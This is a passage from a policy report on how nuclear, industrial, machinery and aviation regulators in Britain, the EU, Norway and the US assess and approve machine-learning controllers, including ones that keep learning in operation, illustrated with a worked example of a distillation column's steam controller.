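Goal-setting avoids these problems but creates another. To judge whether a company has met a goal, inspectors usually compare its methods with good practice, meaning methods that would normally be expected to meet the legal standard. ONR says good practice for AI in the nuclear sector is still emerging and has yet to be validated by extensive use and regulatory scrutiny. An inspector who asks the column's owners whether they have done everything reasonably practicable therefore has little to compare their answer with.

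A regulator could combine the two approaches by setting a few rules that make sense whatever the algorithm does and using goals for the rest. One such rule is "the learning process must not be able to alter the trip".

### Three paradoxes

In 2022, a safety researcher described three paradoxes that companies would have to resolve before they used AI for safety-critical decisions.

The intelligence paradox arises partly because an algorithm needs good data to learn from, but a well-run plant produces very little data about emergencies. The paradox is also about which tasks to hand over to algorithms. People can often make a sensible guess in a situation nobody has seen before, so a company should ask why it wants to replace them as well as how. AI has become much more capable since then, but it is still worth asking why, and regulators now ask a version of this question when they expect companies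 to compare AI with conventional technology.

The transparency paradox comes from the old safety management principle that somebody should double-check important decisions. This principle still applies when an algorithm makes the decision, but nobody can properly check the decision or take responsibility for it if the assumptions behind it are hidden.

According to the verification paradox, someone has to keep checking a learning algorithm for as long as it runs, and regulators shouldn't let critical decisions change unsupervised. This requires regulation, audit tools and competence, which weren't in place at the time, and it was hard to see how a prescriptive regime could provide them. The paradox amounts to a list of what was missing, so readers can compare it with what regulators have done since.

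### The 2023 trial

In 2023, ONR and the Environment Agency, which regulates pollution and radioactive waste in England, tried out a "regulatory sandbox". In a sandbox, regulators and companies work through a realistic proposal together, with no actual permission at stake. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* describes the two proposals they chose. In one, AI used plant data to help find defects in structures. In the other, it guided robot arms inside a glovebox, a sealed box for handling radioactive material.

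Adelard wrote parts of a mock safety case for each. The main claims were that the requirements were good enough, that the system met them at the start, and that it would continue to meet them. The participants then picked the hardest topics and discussed in workshops what evidence each claim would need.

Learning in operation causes problems for the claim about the future. The participants recommended locking the algorithms and controlling every modification. They thought a continuously learning system might serve as an aid with no safety role, but that relying on one for safe operation was unlikely to be justifiable. Adelard later reached a similar conclusion.

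Each British nuclear site has a licence with standard conditions. Condition 22 covers modifications to existing plant and experiments on it, and condition 24 covers operating instructions. ONR and the Environment Agency report that self-learning systems may challenge the current guidance on both. A controller that alters itself every minute is arguably modifying the plant every minute, and its operating instructions may soon be out of date.

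The participants didn't think anyone could yet put a number on the reliability of an AI component. Where its failure could have significant consequences, they advised assuming that it fails, with a probability of 1. This is simple for a component that acts only on demand, since it just gets no credit. For a controller that runs all the time, somebody still has to decide how often it fails. Suppose the column's owners assume six dangerous pressure rises a year instead of 0.2. The reserve controller stops nine in ten, other causes add 0.1 demands a year, and the trip fails on 0.005 of demands:

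overpressure = (6 × 0.1 + 0.1) × 0.005 = 0.0035 a year

A frequency of 0.0035 is 3.5 times the tolerable limit of 0.001. Adding an independent layer that fails one time in ten would reduce it to 0.00035, well within the target. The owners would have to install another valve and sensor, but they could then stop arguing about how good the controller is.

The participants reached a similar answer for the glovebox through different reasoning. The most important engineering change was to replace the box with a containment strong enough to withstand the greatest force the robot arm could exert in any fault. With that containment, nobody would need to predict when the AI might swing the arm the wrong way.

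The two proposals raised very different problems, and the participants saw this as a reason to prefer principles to detailed rules. But two cases are a small sample, and the regulators stress that the findings aren't formal positions.

### Weld images and nuclear waste

ONR led a second British sandbox from September 2025 to March 2026. The Environment Agency, HSE and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator took part, along with four duty-holders: Rolls-Royce Submarines, Sellafield, Nuclear Restoration Services and the company building Hinkley Point C. The University of York and the testing company TÜV SÜD also contributed.

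One use case was weld inspection. An AI model sorts radiographs (X-ray-type images) into those with defects and those without. Another model then identifies which defects matter. A human radiographer reviews every image with a defect that matters, but only a sample of the ones the AI has cleared. The target is to detect 90 per cent of the defects that matter, with 95 per cent confidence.

A test with no misses would need 29 known defects to support that target, because a model that finds exactly 90 per cent of defects has only a 4.7 per cent chance of finding all 29. Even 29 may be hard to collect. ONR notes that good manufacturing leaves few real defects to train on, so developers may need data from other applications or artificial images.

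The human check also adds little to detection. Suppose the model misses one defect in ten and the radiographer looks at 5 per cent of the cleared images, spotting every defect in them. Overall detection rises only from 90 to 90.5 per cent. Such a sample is useful for noticing that the model is getting worse, but the plant needs some other protection against individual missed defects.

The other use case was nuclear waste. In one version, AI identifies particular items to be sorted, and a conventional gamma detector then checks how radioactive they are. The present manual process puts nothing in the wrong category, while the AI detects about 80 per cent of the items it should find. In another version, AI estimates how runny a sludge is from video of falling drops and advises an operator how far to fill a container. Sellafield has published figures showing that the sludge work could save £100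 million to £500 million, so the companies have a strong reason to continue.

The participants found no fundamental reason why either concept would be incompatible with existing regulation, which is encouraging for fixed models. But the project covered only image models that were trained on labelled examples to do a single task and did not learn after that. It therefore provides no evidence about how to regulate a controller that learns while it runs a plant.

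ONR also says that the project confirmed the advantage of goal-setting over rules-based regimes. That claim seems too strong, since nobody tried the same use cases under a rules-based regime, and one aim of the project was to speed up the use of AI. ONR did separate this work from its formal role. An independent team will assess any real application, and the sandbox findings don't bind that team.

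### What regulators in several countries agree on

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), Britain (ONR) and the United States (NRC), sorts AI systems into four regions according to how much a failure could affect safety or security and how far the AI acts on its own. The most difficult region is the one where a failure could be serious and people have too little time to check the AI's output before it takes effect.

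The column's controller acts on its own, and its failure can affect safety even with the trip in place, because a bad controller raises the demand rate on the trip. An owner should therefore hesitate to call the effect small just because the trip is there. The regulators give a similar example, in which an AI system at a nuclear plant recommends less maintenance on the turbine. The turbine then shuts down more often, the reactor shuts down with it, and the reactor's protection systems have to act more often than they should. The AI raises the demand rate on those systems without acting on the reactor directly.

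The three regulators agree that no method exists to quantify the chance that an AI component fails. They also warn that if a system changes in response to feedback, earlier confirmation of its performance can quickly become obsolete. They advise using the simplest technology that will do the job and, where that isn't possible, putting simple protection around the AI.

These principles are neither requirements nor guidance, and one country's acceptance of a system doesn't bind the others. A supplier with a controller in use in Canada would probably have to make its safety case again in Britain, though it could reuse much of the evidence.

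The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) runs an international sandbox called RegLab. NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* describes RegLab's first in-person workshop, where about 30 regulators, operators, suppliers and technologists met in Toronto in October 2025. They studied a system that monitors live plant data for anomalies. According to NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, they concluded that AI has to be able to explain its output, but that where failure would have serious consequences, the plant also needs several layers of protection. This partly answers the transparency paradox, because engineers can check the algorithm's effects even if nobody can fully check its reasoning.

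The participants also considered using AI to justify running a plant closer to its limits. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that they insisted on diverse, redundant barriers for this use and suggested that fixed rules or a physics model could corroborate the AI's output. The column's owners would need such barriers too if they let the learned controller run nearer to 8 bar to save steam.

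A second RegLab workshop, held in Korea in May 2026, came closer to the harder cases. About 40 people from eight countries discussed AI agents that plan maintenance, either under human supervision or fully autonomously, according to NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026). NEA promised a public report on the findings.

### Whether the verification paradox still holds

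Regulation has changed least of the three missing things, partly because it needed the least change. The duties to control modifications and reduce risks to ALARP apply whether or not a plant uses AI, but guidance on how to apply them to a learned model is missing. A 2021 study for ONR found that the regulator's safety principles were strong, but that the guidance under them needed interpretation before anyone could apply it meaningfully to AI.

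Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) sets out how ONR and the industry could fill the gap. Its phases overlap:

| Phase | Time | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 years | Research to identify gaps, and a first regulatory framework for AI |
| 2 | 1–5 years | ONR updates its principles and guidance, and accepts the first AI systems where little depends on their reliability |
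| 3 | 3–10 years | Duty-holders can justify more critical systems, for example in control rooms |

Adelard, a consultancy, drew up the original map in 2021. In March 2026 it judged that the industry was still in the early stages of phase 1. The map is Adelard's advice, and ONR hasn't adopted it as policy.

Inspectors can now ask for a structured argument about a learned model, such as one built with the York method, and can compare the installed file with the tested one. But Adelard doesn't consider the standards for AI mature enough to be a solid basis for assessment. Its risk table uses how easily people or monitors can detect an AI system's failure instead of how often the system fails, because the frequency may be too hard to determine. By that measure, a steam valve that is slightly too far open is worse than one that swings wildly, because people may not notice it for weeks.

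Regulators and their advisers also haven't settled how much to retest after a change. ONR says that not every change requires complete revalidation and wants duty-holders to assess each change in proportion to its effects. Adelard said in earlier work that any change to a model's training probably does require complete revalidation. Both can be right if the lighter assessment applies to changes around the model, such as a repaired cable, and complete revalidation applies to changes to the model itself. A duty-holder who retrains a model and calls the change minor would have to justify that judgement.

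Competence has improved among the people who attended the workshops, but it remains scarce. The regulators in the second British sandbox said it helped them understand the basic principles of AI, which suggests they were still learning those principles recently.

For a fixed model that engineers retrain offline, the verification paradox is now only a shortage of guidance, mature methods and experienced people. For systems that learn in operation, it is almost unchanged. Both British sandboxes excluded such learning, the earlier one by recommending against it and the later one by leaving it out of scope. This is a reasonable way to meet the demand that critical decisions should never change unsupervised, but it gives regulators no experience of supervising such changes.

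### Outside the nuclear industry

HSE would be the main safety regulator for a British refinery with a column like this one. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable" and makes no exception for software that learns. An employer therefore has to assess and control the risks of a learned controller as it would those of a pump.

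Refineries don't hold a site licence from HSE as nuclear plants do from ONR, so in most cases their owners could install a new controller without asking HSE first. An inspector may see it only at the next visit, or after an accident. Safety therefore depends more on the company's own control of changes, and an owner who wants an outside opinion before switching the controller on will usually have to arrange one.

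Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, also relies mainly on goals. Its regulations largely state what a safety function has to achieve, and the guidelines recommend standards for achieving it. A company can depart from a recommended standard if it can show that its own solution meets the requirement. When a learned model doesn't fit a conventional standard for programmable safety equipment, an oil company has to make and defend its own argument that the model meets the requirement.

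### The regulator's tools

Regulators that set goals can still intervene in detail. Their tools for doing this vary between industries, and few regulators can use all of them everywhere.

| Tool | How a regulator might use it on the column | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on a licence or permit | Forbid learning while the controller can move the valve | Changes that nobody has approved |
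| Hold point | Require consent before the owners go from advice to control | Projects that gain authority faster than evidence |
| Limited trial | Allow small steam changes for three months, on day shifts | Lack of operating experience |
| Inspection of change records | Compare the installed version with the one in the safety case | A safety case that no longer describes the plant |
| Independent assessor | Have an outside specialist examine the model and its data | Developers who check their own work, and inspectors who don't know AI |
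| Order to stop | Make the owners switch to the reserve controller | Immediate danger |

A condition works best when an inspector can check it without understanding the model. For example, an inspector can verify in a few minutes that the parameter file is read-only, but a requirement that the controller be "trustworthy" is useless because an inspector can't check it.

Hold points delay updates. The column's staged update takes about four months. If the regulator needed six weeks at each of two hold points, the update would take about seven months. The owners could then no longer manage two updates a year and might keep an ageing model for too long. The regulator would do better to use hold points for the first installation and for any change outside an agreed plan, and to inspect routine updates afterwards.

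Trials are useful when a regulator doesn't yet know how strict to be. ONR suggests that operators start with tighter controls and relax them as they learn, provided the system can fail safely. It adds that designers need to allow for this from the start.

Inspectors check only a sample of records, and a small sample can easily miss violations. Suppose a site makes 100 software changes a year and five of them skipped a required test. An inspector who examines 10 changes at random has a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. Examining 30 raises the chance to 84 per cent. If a controller changes every minute, no realistic sample would help, and the inspector would have to examine the limits on the learning process instead.

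An independent assessor can supply knowledge that the regulator lacks, but the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case didn't check it properly. A regulator should ask what the assessor personally tested and whether the assessor's next contract depends on the assessment's outcome.

HSE inspectors can issue a prohibition notice, which stops an activity that risks serious injury. The column's owners could easily obey a notice to stop using the learned controller because the reserve controller can take over. Obeying would be much harder if they had come to depend on the learned controller, so a regulator should check that the plant can run without it before a notice is needed.

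### Where goal-setting is weak

Goal-setting regulation relies on the duty-holder knowing more about its plant than the regulator does. This is usually true of a conventional trip system, but the supplier may be the only one who knows what data a learned controller was trained on. ONR expects duty-holders to be "intelligent customers" who understand what they buy and how it can fail, but says the skills for this are currently limited in the nuclear sector.

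Suppliers may also refuse to share training data or test results, which they regard as commercial secrets. The duty-holder is still legally accountable, whatever the contract says. If the column's supplier won't say whether the training data included hot weather, the owners can't support a claim about hot weather. They should agree on access to this information before they sign the contract, because they will have little power to get it afterwards.

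A shortage of expertise affects regulators that set goals more than those that prescribe rules, because judging a safety argument takes more skill than checking a date. If 50 sites each submit two updates a year and each assessment takes a specialist 10 working days, assessing updates alone would take 1,000 working days a year, or about five full-time specialists. People who know both AI and process plants are hard to hire, and the companies they would inspect also want them. Without them, a regulator may accept a well-written argument that it can't properly test.

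Sandboxes help to train inspectors, but they take a lot of staff time, and the British ones depended on competitive government grants. The fund behind the second sandbox had at most £3.6 million for projects by several regulators. ONR is considering whether the industry could pay for future ones. Industry funding would be more reliable, but regulators would have to ensure that the companies paying don't choose which questions to leave out.

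Live data might ease the shortage by letting an inspector watch many plants from one desk. The RegLab participants saw benefits for regulators, but also a possible shift in legal responsibility. If an inspector can see the column's pressure rising and says nothing, the owners may argue after an accident that the regulator had accepted the risk. A regulator with access to live data should state in advance that monitoring a plant doesn't mean approving how it is run.

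The last weakness is at the boundaries between sites and between regulators. Each duty-holder makes a case for its own site, and each regulator examines only the part it has powers over. Suppose the boilers that supply the column belong to a power company next door, which also runs the steam-sharing algorithm. HSE might inspect the column and the Environment Agency might check the boilers' emissions, while nobody examines how the two algorithms respond to each other. Both companies could meet their own goals and still produce the growing swings that separate tests miss. In the British power cut of 2019, a disturbance on the grid crossed a similar boundary and stopped trains.

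The British sandboxes made a good start by bringing several regulators together, but the column needs something more routine. The regulators could require each company's safety case to name every algorithm the company's system exchanges messages with, the version it was tested against, and who must be told before that version changes. One regulator could then lead oversight of the connection and have the two companies test it together.

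If a supplier has sold the same controller to 20 plants and an inspector finds a dangerous fault in one, an order to that plant's owner does not protect the other 19. The regulator has to warn those plants separately, unless somebody also has authority over the product before it is sold.

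## How product approval treats machinery and aircraft that learn

Product law applies to manufacturers and what they put on sale, whereas the duties of the column's owners concern how they run one plant. When 20 plants have bought the same faulty controller, an authority can act fastest through the company that sold it, and product law gives the authority the power to do so.

### Why approval assumes that the product stays the same

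Before a manufacturer can sell a machine in the European Union, it must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the design meets the legal safety requirements. For most machines, the manufacturer does this itself and then adds the CE marking to declare that the machine complies. Some riskier products need a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to assess them.

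Notified bodies rarely examine every copy of a product. In one common procedure, they examine the design, and the manufacturer must then make sure that each copy it sells matches it. They can also approve the manufacturer's quality system, or examine a single unit, which suits one-off machines. All three procedures assume that the buyer gets the product the notified body approved, and that it will still be the same a year later, apart from wear.

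If a supplier sells 100 copies of a controller that adjusts itself every day, the copies will all differ after a month, but the certificate describes only how they behaved on the first day.

The manufacturer remains responsible after the sale. If it has reason to believe that a product doesn't comply, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall the product, and it must warn the national authorities if the product is dangerous. When a fault is found at one plant, this protects the other 19 if they all use the same fixed model. But if each copy has learned from a different plant, the manufacturer may not know which copies have the fault.

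### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The EU's new Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027. The consolidated text, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines machinery broadly as linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system and a specific application. The regulation also covers safety components, including software sold separately to perform a safety function.

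Part A of Annex I lists six categories that a notified body must always assess. Four are familiar equipment, such as vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in. For these machines, the notified body assesses only the built-in system.

Annex III contains the design requirements. The table applies some of them to an imaginary learning controller that comes with its own motor-driven valve.

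| Requirement in Annex III | What it could mean for the valve |
|---|---|
| The machine doesn't act beyond its defined task and movement space | Learning can't open the valve past 60 per cent |
| Neither the machine nor its operators can change settings or rules where this could create a hazardous situation, even during learning | Learning can't raise that cap or remove a rate limit |
| People can correct the machine at all times | An operator can restore the old settings |
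| The machine records its safety-related decisions, and the records last a year | An authority can check why the valve stayed open |
| A log of interventions and new versions of safety software lasts five years | An authority can find out which version was running |
| Where relevant, the machine tells operators what it is going to do and why | "Closing the valve because the pressure is rising" |

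These requirements allow learning in operation, but the manufacturer has to show that the learning process can't reach a hazardous setting. It can probably do that for one gain with a cap, but not for most neural networks. Under Annex III, a manufacturer that can't meet every objective with current technology has to come as close as possible. It is hard to predict what a notified body would accept as close enough for a network that nobody can check completely.

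A year is a short time to keep decision records. At the column's original rate of 0.1 trip demands a year, any one year's records have only about a 10 per cent chance of including a demand. Plant operators who want to learn from rare events should keep records for much longer.

Article 2 excludes some machinery used where learning machines could do serious harm. The exclusions include seagoing vessels and mobile offshore units, along with the machinery on board. A pipe-handling robot could therefore need a notified body on a fixed platform but not on a mobile drilling rig, where maritime rules would apply instead. Equipment for nuclear installations is excluded only if complying with the Regulation might undermine the installation's nuclear safety, so an ordinary crane in a nuclear plant's warehouse probably isn't exempt.

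### Whether a fixed model is "self-evolving"

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", so manufacturers disagree with their advisers, and advisers with each other, about whether the term covers the most common case, a safety component that was produced by machine learning but whose parameters no longer change.

On a narrow reading, a fixed model doesn't count as "evolving", because the word normally describes something that is still changing. Annex III supports this reading. It requires manufacturers to assess hazards that might arise during the machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour. A fixed model doesn't evolve after the sale, so there would be no such hazards to assess.

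A broad reading gives more weight to the phrase "using machine learning approaches". The law firm Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) adopts this reading and concludes that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions will need a notified body. Intertek (2025) reaches a similar result through what it calls a capability-based interpretation, which doesn't depend only on when the learning happens. Intertek is a testing company, so it could gain work from the broad reading. But it also points out that only a small subset of deployed models keep learning, so the narrow reading would leave the two new categories almost empty.

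The Regulation's reasons for putting products in Part A also favour the broad reading. They include a lack of suitable standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, both of which apply to a fixed neural network.

The practical difference depends on the product:

| Product | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component that learns in operation | Notified body | Notified body |
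| Fixed learned model that detects people near a machine | Notified body, unless the manufacturer fully applies harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement | Notified body |
| Fixed learned safety software outside every other category in Annex I | Manufacturer assesses it alone | Notified body |
| Learned controller with no safety function | Usually the manufacturer alone | Usually the manufacturer alone |

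Harmonised standards are European standards that give manufacturers a recognised way to show compliance. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, reports that no harmonised standard under the Regulation covers AI yet. So the detector in the second row currently has to go to a notified body under either reading. The dispute matters most for the third row.

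Official guidance hasn't settled the question. Draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, show that in April an editorial group was still drafting the guide to the Regulation. According to IBF Solutions, the Commission has released draft chapters on Annex III, but these may still change. The final guide won't bind the courts.

The narrow reading fits the wording better, although the broad one is closer to the purpose. A manufacturer can choose what to do without settling which is right, by comparing the cost of outside assessment with the expected cost of having to withdraw the product. Suppose, for illustration, that assessment costs €50,000 and withdrawal costs €1 million. Assessment by a notified body is then worth paying for if the manufacturer thinks there is more than a 5 per cent chance that the authorities will adopt the broad reading.

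### When a change counts as a new product

Under Article 3(16), a change to a machine after its sale is a "substantial modification" only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It makes further protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require altering the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong.

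A person or company that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine and must repeat the conformity assessment. Private individuals who modify their own machines are exempt.

Suppose the column's controller and valve count as machinery, and its owners retrain the model in a way the supplier hadn't planned. Demands on the trip rise from 0.1 to 0.5 a year, so overpressure becomes five times as frequent. The retraining meets the first two conditions, but the third depends on what the owners do next. Adding a second steam valve and rewiring the trip to operate it would probably make this a substantial modification, but just testing the trip every four months instead probably wouldn't. The legal status of the retraining therefore depends on the fix, which gives the owners a reason to prefer the one with less paperwork.

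The first condition excludes changes that the manufacturer planned. If the supplier planned two retrained versions a year, neither is a substantial modification, however much it alters the controller. But the supplier must assess the foreseeable hazards of any intended self-evolving behaviour before the sale. Standard EU type examination also requires the manufacturer to tell the notified body about changes to an approved type that might affect its compliance.

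This is similar to approving medical device changes in advance, but the definition doesn't state how precise the plan has to be. A strict notified body should reject a plan as vague as "the product will improve with experience".

### What the 2026 amendment did

The European Union's AI Act originally applied its high-risk requirements directly to AI safety components in machinery that needed outside assessment. Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, where few of the Act's provisions apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

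The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on areas including risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They don't have to reflect Article 43(4), the Act's rule on reassessing modified systems, so machinery will keep the narrower test of substantial modification unless the Commission goes further than it has to.

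| Period | What applies to a learned safety component in a machine |
|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | The Machinery Directive of 2006 |
| 20 January 2027 to 1 August 2028 | The Machinery Regulation, including outside assessment under Part A and the requirements in Annex III |
| From 2 August 2028 at the latest | The same, plus the AI requirements that the Commission has to add |

The Social Europe opinion piece *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* calls the wait until 2028 a "two-year limbo". It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault.

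The criticism is partly right, because the Machinery Regulation does not yet fully match the AI Act's duties on training data and quality management. But it has requirements specific to learning machines, including the one-year record of decisions. The record requirement covers only self-evolving systems, so whether it applies to the forklift's manufacturer may depend on the dispute about fixed models.

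The amendment that moved machinery to another section also postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk products to 2 August 2028, so they wouldn't have applied to machinery any sooner if it had stayed in Section A. The bigger danger is delay after that date. The European Parliament or the Council can block the Commission's new requirements by objecting within two months, or four if either extends the period. If that happened close to the deadline, machinery could be left without requirements that other products already had to meet.

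Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use standards under the AI Act to show that they meet the corresponding machinery requirements, but only once the AI Act standards exist and are officially recognized.

The amendment also lets member states allow trials of high-risk AI under real conditions for Section B products, which include machinery and aircraft. The company and the authority must first agree on a testing plan. Such trials could supply some of the operating data that developers lack, if the plan keeps independent protection in place.

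### Aircraft that have learned and aircraft that are still learning

Aviation authorities also approve a design before anyone uses it, by issuing a type certificate. They check that each aircraft matches the approved design and require approval for changes to that design. If they discover a dangerous fault, they can order every operator of that aircraft type to correct it. This approach works well for a learned model when every aircraft carries the same version.

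The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. Engineers can assure a particular version of a learned system before it flies, but they would have to continue assuring a learning system after approval, as it changes. The roadmap favours gaining experience with lower-risk uses first.

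The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a detailed proposal on AI trustworthiness in November 2025. It covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and models trained by supervised or unsupervised learning. It leaves more autonomous systems and reinforcement learning for later, so it would not cover a controller like the one at Yokkaichi. EASA's 2024 guidance covered only models that developers freeze before approval.

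| | Fixed model | Model that learns in flight |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | A company can seek approval under existing certification rules, probably with conditions specific to the design | The roadmap recognises the category but gives no accepted method for approving it |
| EASA | The same, and the proposal would add common methods for the systems it covers | Outside the 2024 guidance, with no general method for approval |

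Neither the roadmap nor the proposal authorizes an aircraft to fly. A company with a fixed model still has to meet the ordinary certification rules, which is difficult when engineers can't trace a learned parameter back to a requirement.

The AI Act applies to aviation only indirectly. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes certain aviation rules. For machinery, it must ensure by a deadline that the new rules reflect those requirements. The amendment sets no deadline for aviation, which leaves more room for the industry's own methods.

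The Machinery Regulation would be clearer if it used the FAA's terms. The broad reading would clearly be right if the Regulation used the words "learned or learning", and the narrow one if it used only "learning".

### What each approach would miss on the column

If the column were at a refinery in the EU, most of it probably wouldn't count as machinery, because it is a pressure vessel with no moving parts of its own. The Pressure Equipment Directive would cover the vessel and devices that protect it from overpressure. The amendment left pressure equipment in Section A, so a learned pressure trip could come directly under the AI Act in 2028 while a learned guard on a nearby pump came under machinery law.

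The learned controller is harder to classify. Under the Machinery Regulation, a component is a safety component only if its manufacturer designed or intended it to perform a safety function. The controller is meant to save steam, so it doesn't qualify. The AI Act's amended definition is wider. It excludes systems used only for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

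The supplier could argue that the trip prevents the danger, but overpressure still becomes more frequent if the controller raises the demand rate on the trip. An authority should include such a controller, but the wording is open to dispute, and an assessment under machinery law alone could miss the controller.

Aviation certifiers would probably examine the controller more closely, because they consider how each system's failure affects the whole aircraft. But refineries vary much more than aircraft of the same type. A supplier could have its controller approved on a test column with clean equipment and cool water, then sell it to a plant with a dirty condenser and hot summers, so approval before sale can't replace the owners' own safety case.

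Both approaches are weaker when separately approved products exchange messages. The Machinery Regulation does require that neither connecting another device nor losing a communication network creates a hazardous situation. If several machines work together as one whole towards the same end, it also requires the manufacturer of that whole to assess the risks of their interaction.

The column and the steam-sharing algorithm may have no such manufacturer. Suppose two suppliers sell them separately and each tests its own product against a constant message. The controller multiplies a disturbance by 0.7 and the sharing algorithm multiplies it by 1.2. Together the factor is 0.84, so disturbances die out. The second supplier then releases a planned update with a factor of 1.5:

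new combined factor = 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05

A disturbance now grows from 0.5 to 2.5 tonnes an hour after 33 round trips, or about an hour if each takes two minutes. That is enough to raise the pressure from 7 bar to the trip setting if nothing else intervenes. The controller hasn't changed, and the sharing algorithm's supplier planned its update, so neither product has undergone a substantial modification. The general rule about connected devices still applies, but neither supplier has the other's product to test.

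Aviation deals with this better within a single aircraft. Anyone installing separately approved equipment in a particular aircraft type needs further approval and has to consider how the equipment works with everything else on board. Between aircraft, common standards can partly serve the same purpose. Collision-avoidance units from different manufacturers exchange messages under shared rules, so that if one instructs its pilots to climb, the other instructs its pilots to descend.

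But on 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo Boeing 757 collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The two aircraft's collision-avoidance units had coordinated as designed, instructing the airliner to climb and the 757 to descend. An air traffic controller, who couldn't see those instructions, told the airliner to descend, and its crew followed him. None of this equipment learned, so a common message standard for learning algorithms would leave at least as much to check.

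For the column, the owners could pay one company to act as manufacturer of the combined control system. That company would test the exact pair of versions, include the shared steam main in its risk assessment, and have the right to refuse an update from either supplier. If no company will accept that responsibility, the owners should connect the two products only through a one-way link or fixed allowances, and have the products' effects on each other through the steam main tested before relying on either certificate.
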